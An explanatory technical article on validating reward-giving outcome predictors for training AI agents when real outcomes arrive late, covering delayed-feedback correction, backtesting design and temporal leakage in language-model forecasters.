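# Validating reward-giving outcome predictors against ground truth that arrives late

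## Outcome predictors as a source of reward

An outcome predictor is a model that estimates, when an AI agent finishes a task, a result that nobody will know for weeks or months. Developers who want to train the agent on that result but cannot wait for it use the estimate as the reward instead. The estimate may be wrong, and it is hard to check because the results that would reveal an error arrive after the agent has been trained on it.

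### How a reward changes a policy

A language model that sells software subscriptions might write to a prospective customer, answer questions, and quote a price before the exchange ends. Reinforcement learning improves such an agent by scoring its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples from another source. The agent being trained is the *policy*. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the agent's last action, and the *reward* is a number that measures how good the episode was.

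A policy consists of parameters, often billions of them, which together fix how probable each next word or action is. Training moves these parameters a little at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the common algorithms down to a single expression, which for a whole episode x reads

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log π(x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(x) for the probability that the policy takes the actions in episode x. The gradient, ∇θ log π(x), is the direction in which moving the parameters makes that episode more probable. A is the advantage, roughly how much better the episode was than the policy's average. The update makes the episode more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

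Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, gets its average by having the policy attempt the same task several times. Suppose four attempts at the same customer receive rewards of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55. The mean is 0.35, so the fourth attempt becomes more probable, the first two become less probable, and the third stays about the same. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the four rewards, which changes the size of the steps but not their direction.) Adding 0.1 to every reward would change nothing. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, makes the same point about correctness, noting that an attempt can beat its group's average, and so be reinforced, without being correct.

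This arithmetic includes no check that the rewards are correct. If the 0.55 was a mistake, the update moves the policy toward that mistake just as strongly.

### Why the reward has to be a prediction

Suppose the company cares whether the customer signs a contract within 90 days, and 30% of customers do. It could in principle wait and use the signature as the reward. But these algorithms use the rewards from each batch of episodes to update the policy's parameters, and the updated policy must then generate the next batch. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run at Meta, with on the order of 10,000 such updates in one to two days on 256 processors. With a 90-day wait before each update, the same run would take about 2,500 years.

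The company could instead collect one large batch per quarter and run many updates on it. It would then have four rounds a year, and most updates in each round would use episodes from a policy that earlier updates had already replaced. Even much shorter delays cause problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, work on the advertising system of the short-video company Kuaishou, where the results of interest take seven days to arrive, and call direct optimization on those results impractical.

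A predictor lets a company give rewards without waiting for the outcome, though the company still needs real or simulated customers for the conversations. Another way around the delay is to simulate the whole period. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this with a 90-day quarter at a wholesale buying desk. A third way is to reward something immediately visible, but this is risky. In the same paper, training on short-term restocking scores raised the daily scores but lowered the 90-day result.

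### Notation and the order of events

In this section, x is an episode, Y is its real outcome, L is the outcome delay, and f(x) is the outcome predictor's prediction when the episode ends. For the sales agent, Y is 1 if the customer signs within 90 days and 0 otherwise, L is 90 days, and f(x) estimates the probability that Y will be 1, given everything in the episode. A conversation with f(x) = 0.45 receives a reward of 0.45, whether or not the customer later signs.

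The company starts with old episodes whose outcomes it already knows, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent or from human salespeople. It fits f to them and then freezes f. Next it trains the policy by running new episodes, predicting their outcomes with f, and using the predictions as rewards to update the policy, repeating this thousands of times. The real outcomes of the new episodes arrive later, as *late labels*, and some keep changing for a while after they arrive. If the training run takes two days, it ends almost three months before the company has complete 90-day outcomes for any of its episodes.

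Zhang and colleagues followed this order closely. Their policy is a language model that edits a document of instructions. A second agent, which stays fixed, reads the document and adjusts the settings of the advertising system before a live experiment runs. The predictor estimates the experiment's seven-day result from its first-day signals, so it has slightly more information than the sales agent's predictor would. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 12 million user records from past experiments, in date order, and froze it before training the policy. A composite measure of user engagement and revenue rose by 0.052% with the frozen predictor, but fell by 0.039% when they trained the predictor and policy together. They attributed the fall to the predictor relying too heavily on short-term signals.

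### AdLlama

The fullest public account of the procedure comes from advertising. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests variations on the text of an ad. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the text in one ad. The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) set out to train a better model, AdLlama, on the click-through rate, which is the share of an ad's views that lead to a click.

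Jiang and colleagues took their old episodes from tests in which advertisers had compared several human-written texts for the same ad, holding the image, title and target audience constant. A difference in click-through rate between two of these texts is therefore mostly due to the texts themselves or to chance. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, paired them, and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

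From the pairs they trained a reward model, which is the outcome predictor in this case. It gives each text a score, and the difference between two scores determines the estimated probability that one text beats the other:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(x₁) − f(x₂)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the pairs as well as possible. Only differences in score between texts for the same ad are meaningful.

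Jiang and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of predicting a text's click-through rate. That model was worse at ranking similar texts, which they judged to matter more than predicting the rate. A plausible reason for the worse ranking is that click-through rates depend heavily on the image, the audience and the line of business (a restaurant and an estate agent get very different rates for reasons unrelated to wording). A model can therefore predict rates fairly well by recognizing the kind of ad, but this does little to help a policy choose between two wordings of the same ad.

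On pairs outside its training data, the chosen reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This low accuracy is partly due to noise in the labels. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views yield around 60 clicks, and chance alone shifts that count by about 8 in either direction. If one text's true rate is 3.1% and the other's is 3.3%, the better text gets more clicks in only about 64% of comparisons with 2,000 views each, so even a perfect judge of ad copy would disagree with many of the labels.

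The policy came next. Starting from an improved version of the imitation model, Jiang and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can go. The quantity it maximized was

f(x) − β · (divergence from the starting model) − α · (length of the text)

where β and α set the strength of two penalties. The first keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The second is there because the policy otherwise drifted toward overlong ads. Even with both penalties in place, the reward model's scores kept rising after the texts had begun to get worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages, an early sign of the overestimation that training on a predictor tends to produce. To decide where to stop, the team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements. No clicks on AdLlama's own texts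 entered into the decision.

Those clicks came from a randomized A/B test that ran for ten weeks from 16 February 2024. It covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Roughly half of the advertisers got AdLlama and the rest got the improved imitation model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Without adjustment for the advertisers' past performance, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a gain about twice as large.

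Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever variations do best, so some of the 6.7% gain may have come from giving that system more texts to choose from. This hardly matters to Meta, which gets the extra clicks either way, but it means the 6.7% may overstate how good the reward model was.

Clicks are also a proxy for purchases, which are what advertisers mostly want. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that purchases are so rare per view that they make a far noisier target. The experiment shows that training on predicted clicks raised real clicks, but not whether it raised purchases. AdLlama is also a mild case because its ground truth arrives quickly. A click follows a view within moments, so measuring a text's click rate only requires enough views. With a 90-day contract, the same evidence would have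 arrived much more slowly.

### Three questions about a predictor

Asking whether the sales agent's predictor f "works" can mean asking at least three things, namely whether f was accurate on the old episodes, whether it is accurate on the episodes that the current policy produces, and whether training on it led more customers to sign. The company can answer the first question before training starts. To answer the second, it needs late labels from the current policy's episodes. To answer the third, it also needs a comparison, ideally with customers randomly assigned to the untrained agent, because the signing rate may change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

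The answer to the first question can be yes and the answer to the second no because of *predictor drift*, the growth of a predictor's error over time. Drift can come from a change in the world or a change in the policy, and either is enough without the other. The world changes if, for example, a competitor halves its price, and conversations that used to end in a contract 30% of the time now do so 20% of the time, while f still returns 0.30. The policy changes if, for example, the agent starts offering every customer a long free trial, which was rare in the old episodes. The conversations sound enthusiastic and f gives them 0.60, but only a quarter of the customers sign. Training itself causes this second kind of drift, because an update toward high predictions reinforces episodes that f overrates along with those that deserve a high prediction.

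The AdLlama results address the first and third questions. The reward model was a weak predictor, right on 57% of old pairs, but it was enough to increase real clicks. There is little evidence on the second question, because the reward model's training and test pairs came from human-written ads, and the experiment measured the advertisers' clicks, not the reward model's accuracy on AdLlama's texts. Jiang and colleagues list the single round of training on historical data among their limitations.

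The Kuaishou experiments suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues held the predictor fixed and changed only the algorithm that trained the policy on it. The composite measure rose by the 0.052% already mentioned with their own algorithm, but fell by 0.049% with another, SAGE. Under SAGE, advertising revenue rose by 0.757% on the first day but was down by 0.911% over the seven days. These effects are tiny, and what appears to be the same configuration gained between 0.021% and 0.064% in four separate periods. The gap between the two algorithms is about twice that spread, so it is only suggestive.

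When the delay runs to years, the third question may stay open. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to tell which of two papers from the same field and period would collect more citations. It was right on 77.3% of test pairs, and on 80.9% of pairs from a later year than any in its training data. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the papers swapped places. They then used the predictor as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. Those ideas are unpublished and have no citations to count, so three other language models judged them. The judges preferred the larger trained policy's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same small model without citation training, so most of the apparent improvement did not depend on predicting citations.

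## When a late outcome can be used as a label

Suppose the company with the sales agent checks its predictor f, which estimates the chance that a customer signs within 90 days, on 1,000 of the current policy's conversations. The average prediction for the batch is 30%. After 30 days, 189 customers, or 19%, have signed. This 11-point gap doesn't show that f's predictions are too high, because the other customers still have 60 days to sign.

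Let p be the share of conversations that lead to a signature by day 90, and F(t) the share of those signatures that have appeared by day t. Then

share signed by day t = p · F(t)

Suppose p is 30% for each of 1,000 customers, and the forecast is exactly right, so 300 of them eventually sign. If 63% of the signatures arrive within 30 days, 189 customers, or 19%, have signed by day 30. The forecast then looks 11 points too high if "not yet" is counted as "no". Of the 811 customers who have not signed, 111 still will, so a conversation without a signature on day 30 has about a 14% chance of success.

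Counting such conversations as failures also distorts comparisons. Last week's conversations have had less time to lead to a signing than last quarter's, so the signing rate seems to fall even if nothing has changed. The same problem affects comparisons between actions. Suppose the agent can offer either a short-lived discount or a trial. The discount eventually wins 25% of customers, nine in ten of them within 30 days. The trial eventually wins 40%, half of them within 30 days. On day 30 the discount is ahead by 22.5% to 20%. If the company fitted its predictor to day-30 labels, the discount would earn the higher reward and the policy would learn to offer it.

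### Waiting for the label to mature

A label is mature once nobody expects it to change. If a customer has not signed, the label matures at the deadline, on day 90. Without a deadline it would never mature, because the customer could always sign later. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) makes this point about purchases that follow a click on an ad. A "yes" can also be premature if customers can cancel. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses the same problem with refunds in online shops.

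The company has to wait equally long before labelling signed and unsigned conversations. If it labels each signed conversation on the day the signature arrives, but labels unsigned ones only on day 90, every labelled conversation younger than 90 days is a success.

Waiting is the safest remedy because it requires no knowledge of F, but the labels it produces are old. According to *Personalized Interpolation* (2025), a paper on advertising, waiting even seven days for complete data may leave a model obsolete by the time the data arrive. For the sales agent, 90-day labels come from a policy that training replaced months ago.

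The problem is harder in software engineering. When a programmer submits a code change, some teams use a model to estimate whether it contains a defect, but the label depends on somebody finding the defect. Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, cite an earlier study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which discovery took from one day to over 11 years, with a median typically close to 90 days or lower. A change usually counts as defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and as clean if nobody has found one by the end of a waiting period. Cabral and colleagues judged a 90-day waiting period a good compromise between correct labels and up-to-date ones, and Chitsazian and colleagues adopted it for 20 open-source projects by leaving a corresponding gap between their training and test data.

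For the sales agent, day 90 is part of the definition of success, so a label from that day is correct. But a code change with a defect is defective from the start, even if the defect takes two years to surface, so a clean label at day 90 can be wrong. In a project where the median time for a defect to surface is 90 days, half of the defective changes are labeled clean. If 30% of all changes are defective, 15 of every 85 changes labeled clean (about 18%) are defective. A predictor that matched these labels perfectly would miss half of the defective changes.

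### Modelling the delay

A company that cannot wait for the final outcome can estimate p and F together. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) did this for purchases that follow an ad by up to a month, and most later work on the problem builds on its model. One part of the model estimates the probability p that a user will ever buy. The other estimates how long buyers take, assuming their delays follow an exponential distribution, F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where a larger λ means faster purchases. An exponential delay with a mean of 30 days gives F(30) = 63%, as in the sales example, but it puts 5% of the signatures after day 90.

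Training adjusts both parts to make the record so far as probable as possible. The record contains two kinds of episode:

- A success that arrived after d days has the probability density p · λe^(−λd).
- An episode of age a with no success yet has probability (1 − p) + p · e^(−λa). Either it will never succeed, or it will but needs longer than a.

With p at 30% and a mean delay of 30 days, the second expression is 0.97 on day 3. It would be close to 1 for any p, so a young episode without a success hardly affects the estimate. By day 90 the expression has fallen to 0.71, close to 1 − p, and the episode counts almost fully as a failure.

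In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) list the model's assumptions, which include that the true probability of a purchase does not change over time, that a purchase is final, and that hardly any purchases fall outside the window. They also offer a faster approximation, in which they first fit an ordinary model that counts every "not yet" as a "no". They show that this model is biased low, and then look for the values of p that reproduce its results when multiplied by F at each episode's age. In the sales example, this amounts to dividing 19% by 0.63.

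The exponential curve is the most doubtful part. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) replaces it with a curve whose shape comes from the data, and predicted purchases better on a real dataset. But one curve may not be enough. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021), from work at Google, reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of curves, and can change over time. Zhang and colleagues also found that results at Kuaishou build up at different speeds in different groups of users. Even a flexible curve is a guess beyond the oldest ages in the data.

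*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty for the same company's ads. Early labels depend only on the product of p, the eventual success rate, and F, the share of those successes that have arrived so far, so by themselves they cannot distinguish a low success rate from slow successes. A 19% signing rate on day 30 fits both p = 30% with F(30) = 63% and p = 21% with F(30) = 90%.

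Li and colleagues therefore train p and F on different evidence. They use each click once, at a fixed early age, to adjust p while F stays fixed. They use each purchase, whenever it arrives, to adjust only F. The purchases that arrive on a given day come from clicks on many earlier days, which can bias F. If traffic has recently doubled, for example, recent clicks supply more of the purchases, and the delays look shorter than they are. To correct for this, they weight each past period by the number of purchases their predictor expected from its clicks. In a live test, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1%.

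The correction is exact only if those expectations are right on average and delays within each group of clicks are stable. Li and colleagues say their system meets these conditions only approximately. That may be good enough for an advertising company, but it is more of a problem for a company checking a reward, because the predictor being checked supplies the weights.

### Weighting the outcomes that have arrived

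The company can change how much each episode counts instead of building the delay into the predictor. If 63% of the signatures have arrived, each counts as 1/0.63 signatures, or about 1.59, which turns the 189 back into 300. Each of the 811 unsigned conversations counts as 0.86 of a failure because it has an 86% chance of being a real one, which brings the failures down to 700. Yasui and Fujita (2020) applied importance weights, the general technique behind this, to advertising in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*. They proved that the resulting estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, and their method beat the existing one on stored data and online.

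The weights are usually estimated from older episodes with mature labels, so the method is valid only if new episodes have the same F as old ones. The estimate is also noisy when episodes are young. If only 5% of signatures arrive within three days, each one counts as 20, and a batch of 1,000 conversations yields an estimate of 30% with a standard error of nearly 8 points. On day 30 the standard error is 2 points, and with mature labels it is 1.4. If some customers, such as public bodies, never sign before day 45, the day-30 estimate omits their successes because they have no signatures to weight.

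### When the policy changes the delay

Both corrections take F from past data, but a policy in training may well change it. An agent that learns to offer expiring discounts will get its signatures sooner, while one that learns to involve the customer's lawyers will get them later. The table shows what happens if the company keeps dividing the day-30 rate by the old 0.63.

| Policy | True 90-day rate | F(30) | Signed by day 30 | Estimated 90-day rate |
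|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 30% | 63% | 19% | 30% |
| Faster, equally good | 30% | 90% | 27% | 43% |
| Slower, equally good | 30% | 40% | 12% | 19% |
| Faster, but worse | 21% | 90% | 19% | 30% |

The last row is the most worrying because the policy has lost almost a third of its customers and the corrected figure has not changed. If f still returns 30%, it appears perfectly calibrated. This is also a likely direction for the error, at least if the predictor learned from early outcomes, because the policy is then rewarded for speed.

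The company can get a partial warning from the timing of the first signatures. If a third of the old policy's 30-day signatures came in the first ten days but two thirds of the new policy's do, F has changed. But the first 30 days don't determine what will happen in the next 60, so the company still has to follow some of the new policy's conversations to day 90.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Some emails never get a label because the system never sends them. Suppose the policy writes four opening emails to the same customer, with predictions of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55, and the system sends only the last. The other three will never have an outcome, and counting them as failures would be wrong. The emails that do get an outcome are also a skewed sample, because the system picked them for their high predictions, and some predictions are high only because of errors in f.

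Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, separate these problems with a simple indicator. For a prediction made at time s, it is

O(t) = 1[s + D ≤ t] · A

where D is the delay of the label. The first factor is 1 once the label has had time to arrive, and A is 1 if anyone ever supplies it. A label that is merely late has A = 1. When the system's own decision determines whether there will be an outcome, as with the emails, A depends on the prediction. In the remaining case someone seeks labels for only a chosen subset, perhaps because each one requires a phone call. If chance alone decides whom to call, the answers represent all episodes and there are just fewer of them.

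Other ways of choosing do not have this property. In active learning, for example, the system requests the labels that would be most useful for training. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) points out that when these labels arrive late, the system keeps requesting similar ones while the first are pending, and that a label may be out of date by the time it arrives.

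Prati and de Faria compared the cases in simulations of a classifier that approves or flags incoming items. They estimated its recall, the share of actual positives that it flags, using only the labels available at the time. When every label arrived, but late, the estimate was off by 0.007 on average. When approved items always got a label but only 10% of flagged items did, the estimate was too low by 0.43, and adding the delay did not change that error. For example, if the classifier flags 80 of 100 actual positives, labels arrive for about 8 of those 80 and for all 20 that it missed, so recall appears to be 8/28, or 29%, instead of 80%.

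The tiny effect of delay that Prati and de Faria found may not apply to the sales agent. They left pending items out instead of counting them as negatives, and their average delay was a quarter of the period over which they measured performance. The sales agent's delay is many times longer than its whole training run.

Their remedy is to give each unlabelled item a provisional label, which is its probability of being positive, estimated by adjusting the classifier's scores to match the labels that have arrived. This cut the error in recall from 0.43 to about 0.01. It works only if the labelled items are representative of unlabelled items with the same score, and it partly fails when positive and negative labels take different times to arrive. When positives took 60 steps on average and negatives took 5, the provisional labels worsened a nearly unbiased estimate by about 0.05. This matters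 for the sales agent because a "yes" can come on any day, but a "no" comes only on day 90.

The scores must be adjusted. Prati and de Faria also tried a classifier's raw scores as provisional labels on a stream of real credit card transactions with simulated gaps in the labels. This gave an estimated F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.95, when the true value was 0.01. The classifier had flagged every unlabeled transaction, so its own scores confirmed its flags. A company that filled in missing outcomes with f(x) to check f would make the same mistake.

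Here too, the alternative is to weight each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of getting a label, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. In one simulation, weights based on the true chances gave an average error in recall of 0.03, though the error varied far more from run to run than with provisional labels. In another simulation, flagged positives were six times as likely to get a label as flagged negatives, and leaving this difference out of the weights overstated recall by 0.23.

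Evaluators know the true chance of observing an outcome only if they set it themselves, which is one argument for choosing at random which episodes to follow up. For the emails, the company would have to send some customers a randomly chosen draft and record at the time how likely each draft was to be chosen. Otherwise it will never learn whether the low predictions for some drafts were accurate.

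## Backtesting a predictor on past episodes

A company that has mature labels for its old episodes can test a predictor before it trains any policy on it. In a *backtest*, it picks a date in the past, builds the predictor it could have built on that date, and compares the predictions with what happened afterwards. For the sales agent, with its 90-day outcome, one round goes as follows:

1. Pick a test date, such as 1 July.
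2. Take the conversations whose labels were mature by then, which means those that ended by 2 April.
3. Fit f to them, using as inputs only what was on record when each conversation ended.
4. Freeze f and let it predict the outcome of every conversation that ended in July, again from what was on record at the time.
5. Score the predictions against the mature labels, the last of which arrived on 29 October.
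6. Move the test date to 1 August and start again.

| Test date | Training conversations ended by | Test conversations ended in | Last test label mature on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 2 April | July | 29 October |
| 1 August | 3 May | August | 29 November |
| 1 September | 3 June | September | 29 December |

Backtesting on several different months is better than on one because any single month may be unusual. Nothing that goes into the predictor, including its prompt, should draw on the outcomes or conversations from the month being tested. If someone rewrites the prompt in November after reading the July conversations, July is no longer a fair test.

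Investors test trading strategies in much the same way. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends "walk-forward" splits, which move through time like the rounds above, with a gap (an "embargo") between training and test data.

### Why the split needs dates and a gap

Many tests in machine learning instead split the data at random, which can hide errors the predictor would have made in use. Suppose the competitor's price cut from the earlier example comes on 1 June and lowers the signing rate from 30% to 20%. A random split of the year's conversations puts many from June and July into the training data, so f can learn the new rate and correctly predict about 20% for the July conversations in the test data. But a company that built f on 1 July, with labels only for conversations up to 2 April, would have predicted 30%, which is 10 points too high.

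Splitting at 1 July solves this only if there is a gap of one outcome delay between the training and test data. Without the gap, the training data would include the June conversations with their final labels, and f could still learn the 20% rate. On 1 July nobody knew which June customers would sign, and the last of those labels matured on 28 September. With the gap, f predicts 30% for July, and the backtest shows the error the company would have made.

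Because of the gap, f can't learn from the latest 90 days. The company can still use early signatures from that period, with a correction for the delay, but only as they stood on 1 July.

### Restoring the old record

Inputs, like labels, can leak information from after the prediction date. Suppose the customer database has a field for the account manager, which the company fills in only after a customer signs. In a backtest on today's copy of the database, f could predict signatures almost perfectly from that field, but the field would be empty whenever f had to predict a new outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in financial databases. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 may therefore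 use numbers that no investor had at the time.

Predictors that search the web are harder to backtest. A sales predictor might look up whether a customer has just announced layoffs, and in a backtest the search should return only what was online when the conversation ended. Developers usually rely on the search engine's date filter, which often lets later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 questions opened on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers were already known, and a language model checked about 100 pages per question for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and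 55%.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new sidebars. Next to an article from 2016 was a link to a story about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Dates are wrong. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
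- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure the effect, they had the same language model forecast 93 questions from 2025. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 without any search results, 0.24 with clean pages, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an average question would be smaller.

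The leaks were also more common for older questions. About 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025. In a backtest with rolling dates, this would make f seem to get worse over time even if its real accuracy never changed.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when the pages themselves are old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. They suggest using a simple keyword search or an older ranking model instead, though either may find less useful pages.

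Another option is to have a language model check each search result and remove it if it gives away the answer or shows any sign of a later date. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* and tested five models on 61 past questions. The models scored between 48 and 69 points out of 100 with open web access, and between 23 and 35 with the filter. Chai and colleagues chose this over a simple date rule because one date can't describe a page that keeps changing, such as a continually updated table of share prices.

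Some of that drop may not be due to leakage. The filter receives the correct answer so that it can detect text that reveals it, and it sometimes removes old articles that leaked nothing and only pointed in the right direction. Removing updated pages can also make a predictor look too good. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version of an updated article may have been misleading, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with it.

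A frozen copy of the web avoids most of these problems, but it covers only a small part of what was online. For its own agent, the company can save every search result along with the conversation. This doesn't work for testing a new predictor that runs different searches.

### Outcomes that the model has already read

If f is a language model, its pretraining data may include information about the outcome. Few sales software contracts make the news, but a customer's bankruptcy or a competitor's price cut does, and knowing about either can improve a "forecast" about last year. Asking the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't reliably work, because models are poor at judging when they learned something.

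Testing only on episodes from after the model's training cutoff helps ensure that it hasn't already seen the outcomes, but published cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, at least if nobody adds newer facts to its prompt. But if outcomes take 90 days to arrive, a model released on 1 July has no mature test labels until 29 September, so the backtest no longer avoids the wait.

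Developers who can't wait for new outcomes often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. When they split each model's questions into an older and a newer half, four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for how well human forecasters did on the same questions. This is probably because a model knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, which is a legitimate advantage. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same few months, the gaps shrank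 to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant.

They also prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from memorised answers, however many questions there are. A predictor with a Brier score of 0.15 on old questions might be forecasting well, or it might have memorised some of the answers and would score 0.22 without them.

#### How much a partial memory helps

A faint memory of the outcome can improve the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie model a leaky prediction P as a mixture of the honest prediction H and the outcome Y:

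P = (1 − w) · H + w · Y

where w is between 0 (no leakage) and 1 (full recall). The error P − Y is then (1 − w) times the honest error, and the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest one. The improvement due to leakage is therefore

(H − Y)² · w(2 − w)

If the prediction without leakage is 0.30 and the customer signs, the squared error is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.65 and the squared error falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. The formula also implies that leakage reduces the error most on surprising outcomes, where the error without leakage is large.

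To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the reports for one copy. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. On questions with no reports, the two copies scored about the same. Training on the outcomes improved the Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with one report, about 0.04 with 16 reports, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the leakage on the hardest questions.

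#### Adjusting the score

One way to estimate leakage in a real model is to compare it with a second model that can't have memorised any of the answers but whose knowledge ages in the same way. The second model's advantage on older questions comes from recency alone, so subtracting it from the first model's advantage leaves an estimate of the leakage. Evaluators can then add this estimate to the first model's Brier score, so that a measured 0.15 with an estimated leakage of 0.03 becomes an adjusted 0.18.

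Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5 and split the questions at July 2025. GPT-5 did about 0.04 better on the older questions.

| Model | Advantage on older questions | After subtracting GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |

None of the adjusted figures is significantly above zero. Two are significantly below it, perhaps because GPT-5's knowledge ages faster than the other models', which would make the method subtract too much. The estimates depend heavily on the comparison model. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055.

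These results don't rule out leakage in the five models. The test could reliably detect only leakage of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and 16 reports per question produced less than that in the experiment with the two copies. The test would also miss leakage that helped equally before and after July 2025.

The other option is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff, where memorised answers would stop, because the benefit of legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop when they compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had submitted before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A drop like this is decent evidence of leakage but a poor measure of its size. In the experiment with the two copies, the same method gave 0.052 when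 the true average was 0.024, partly because most of the planted outcomes were "no" and the leaky copy had become too inclined to answer "no" on later questions.

If a company is checking a reward, I would treat such adjustments as a fallback, because recording predictions now and scoring them in 90 days avoids this kind of leakage.

 

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), the same two researchers try to prevent leakage instead of measuring it. Their system splits the model's stated reasons for a forecast into individual claims, dates each one, and has the model rewrite the forecast if any claim comes from after the test date.

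### Questions chosen in hindsight

A case's inclusion in a backtest can reveal how it ended. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been certain before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had an answer only because the event had happened early. An example from the first set is whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled by 2024 only if the answer was yes.

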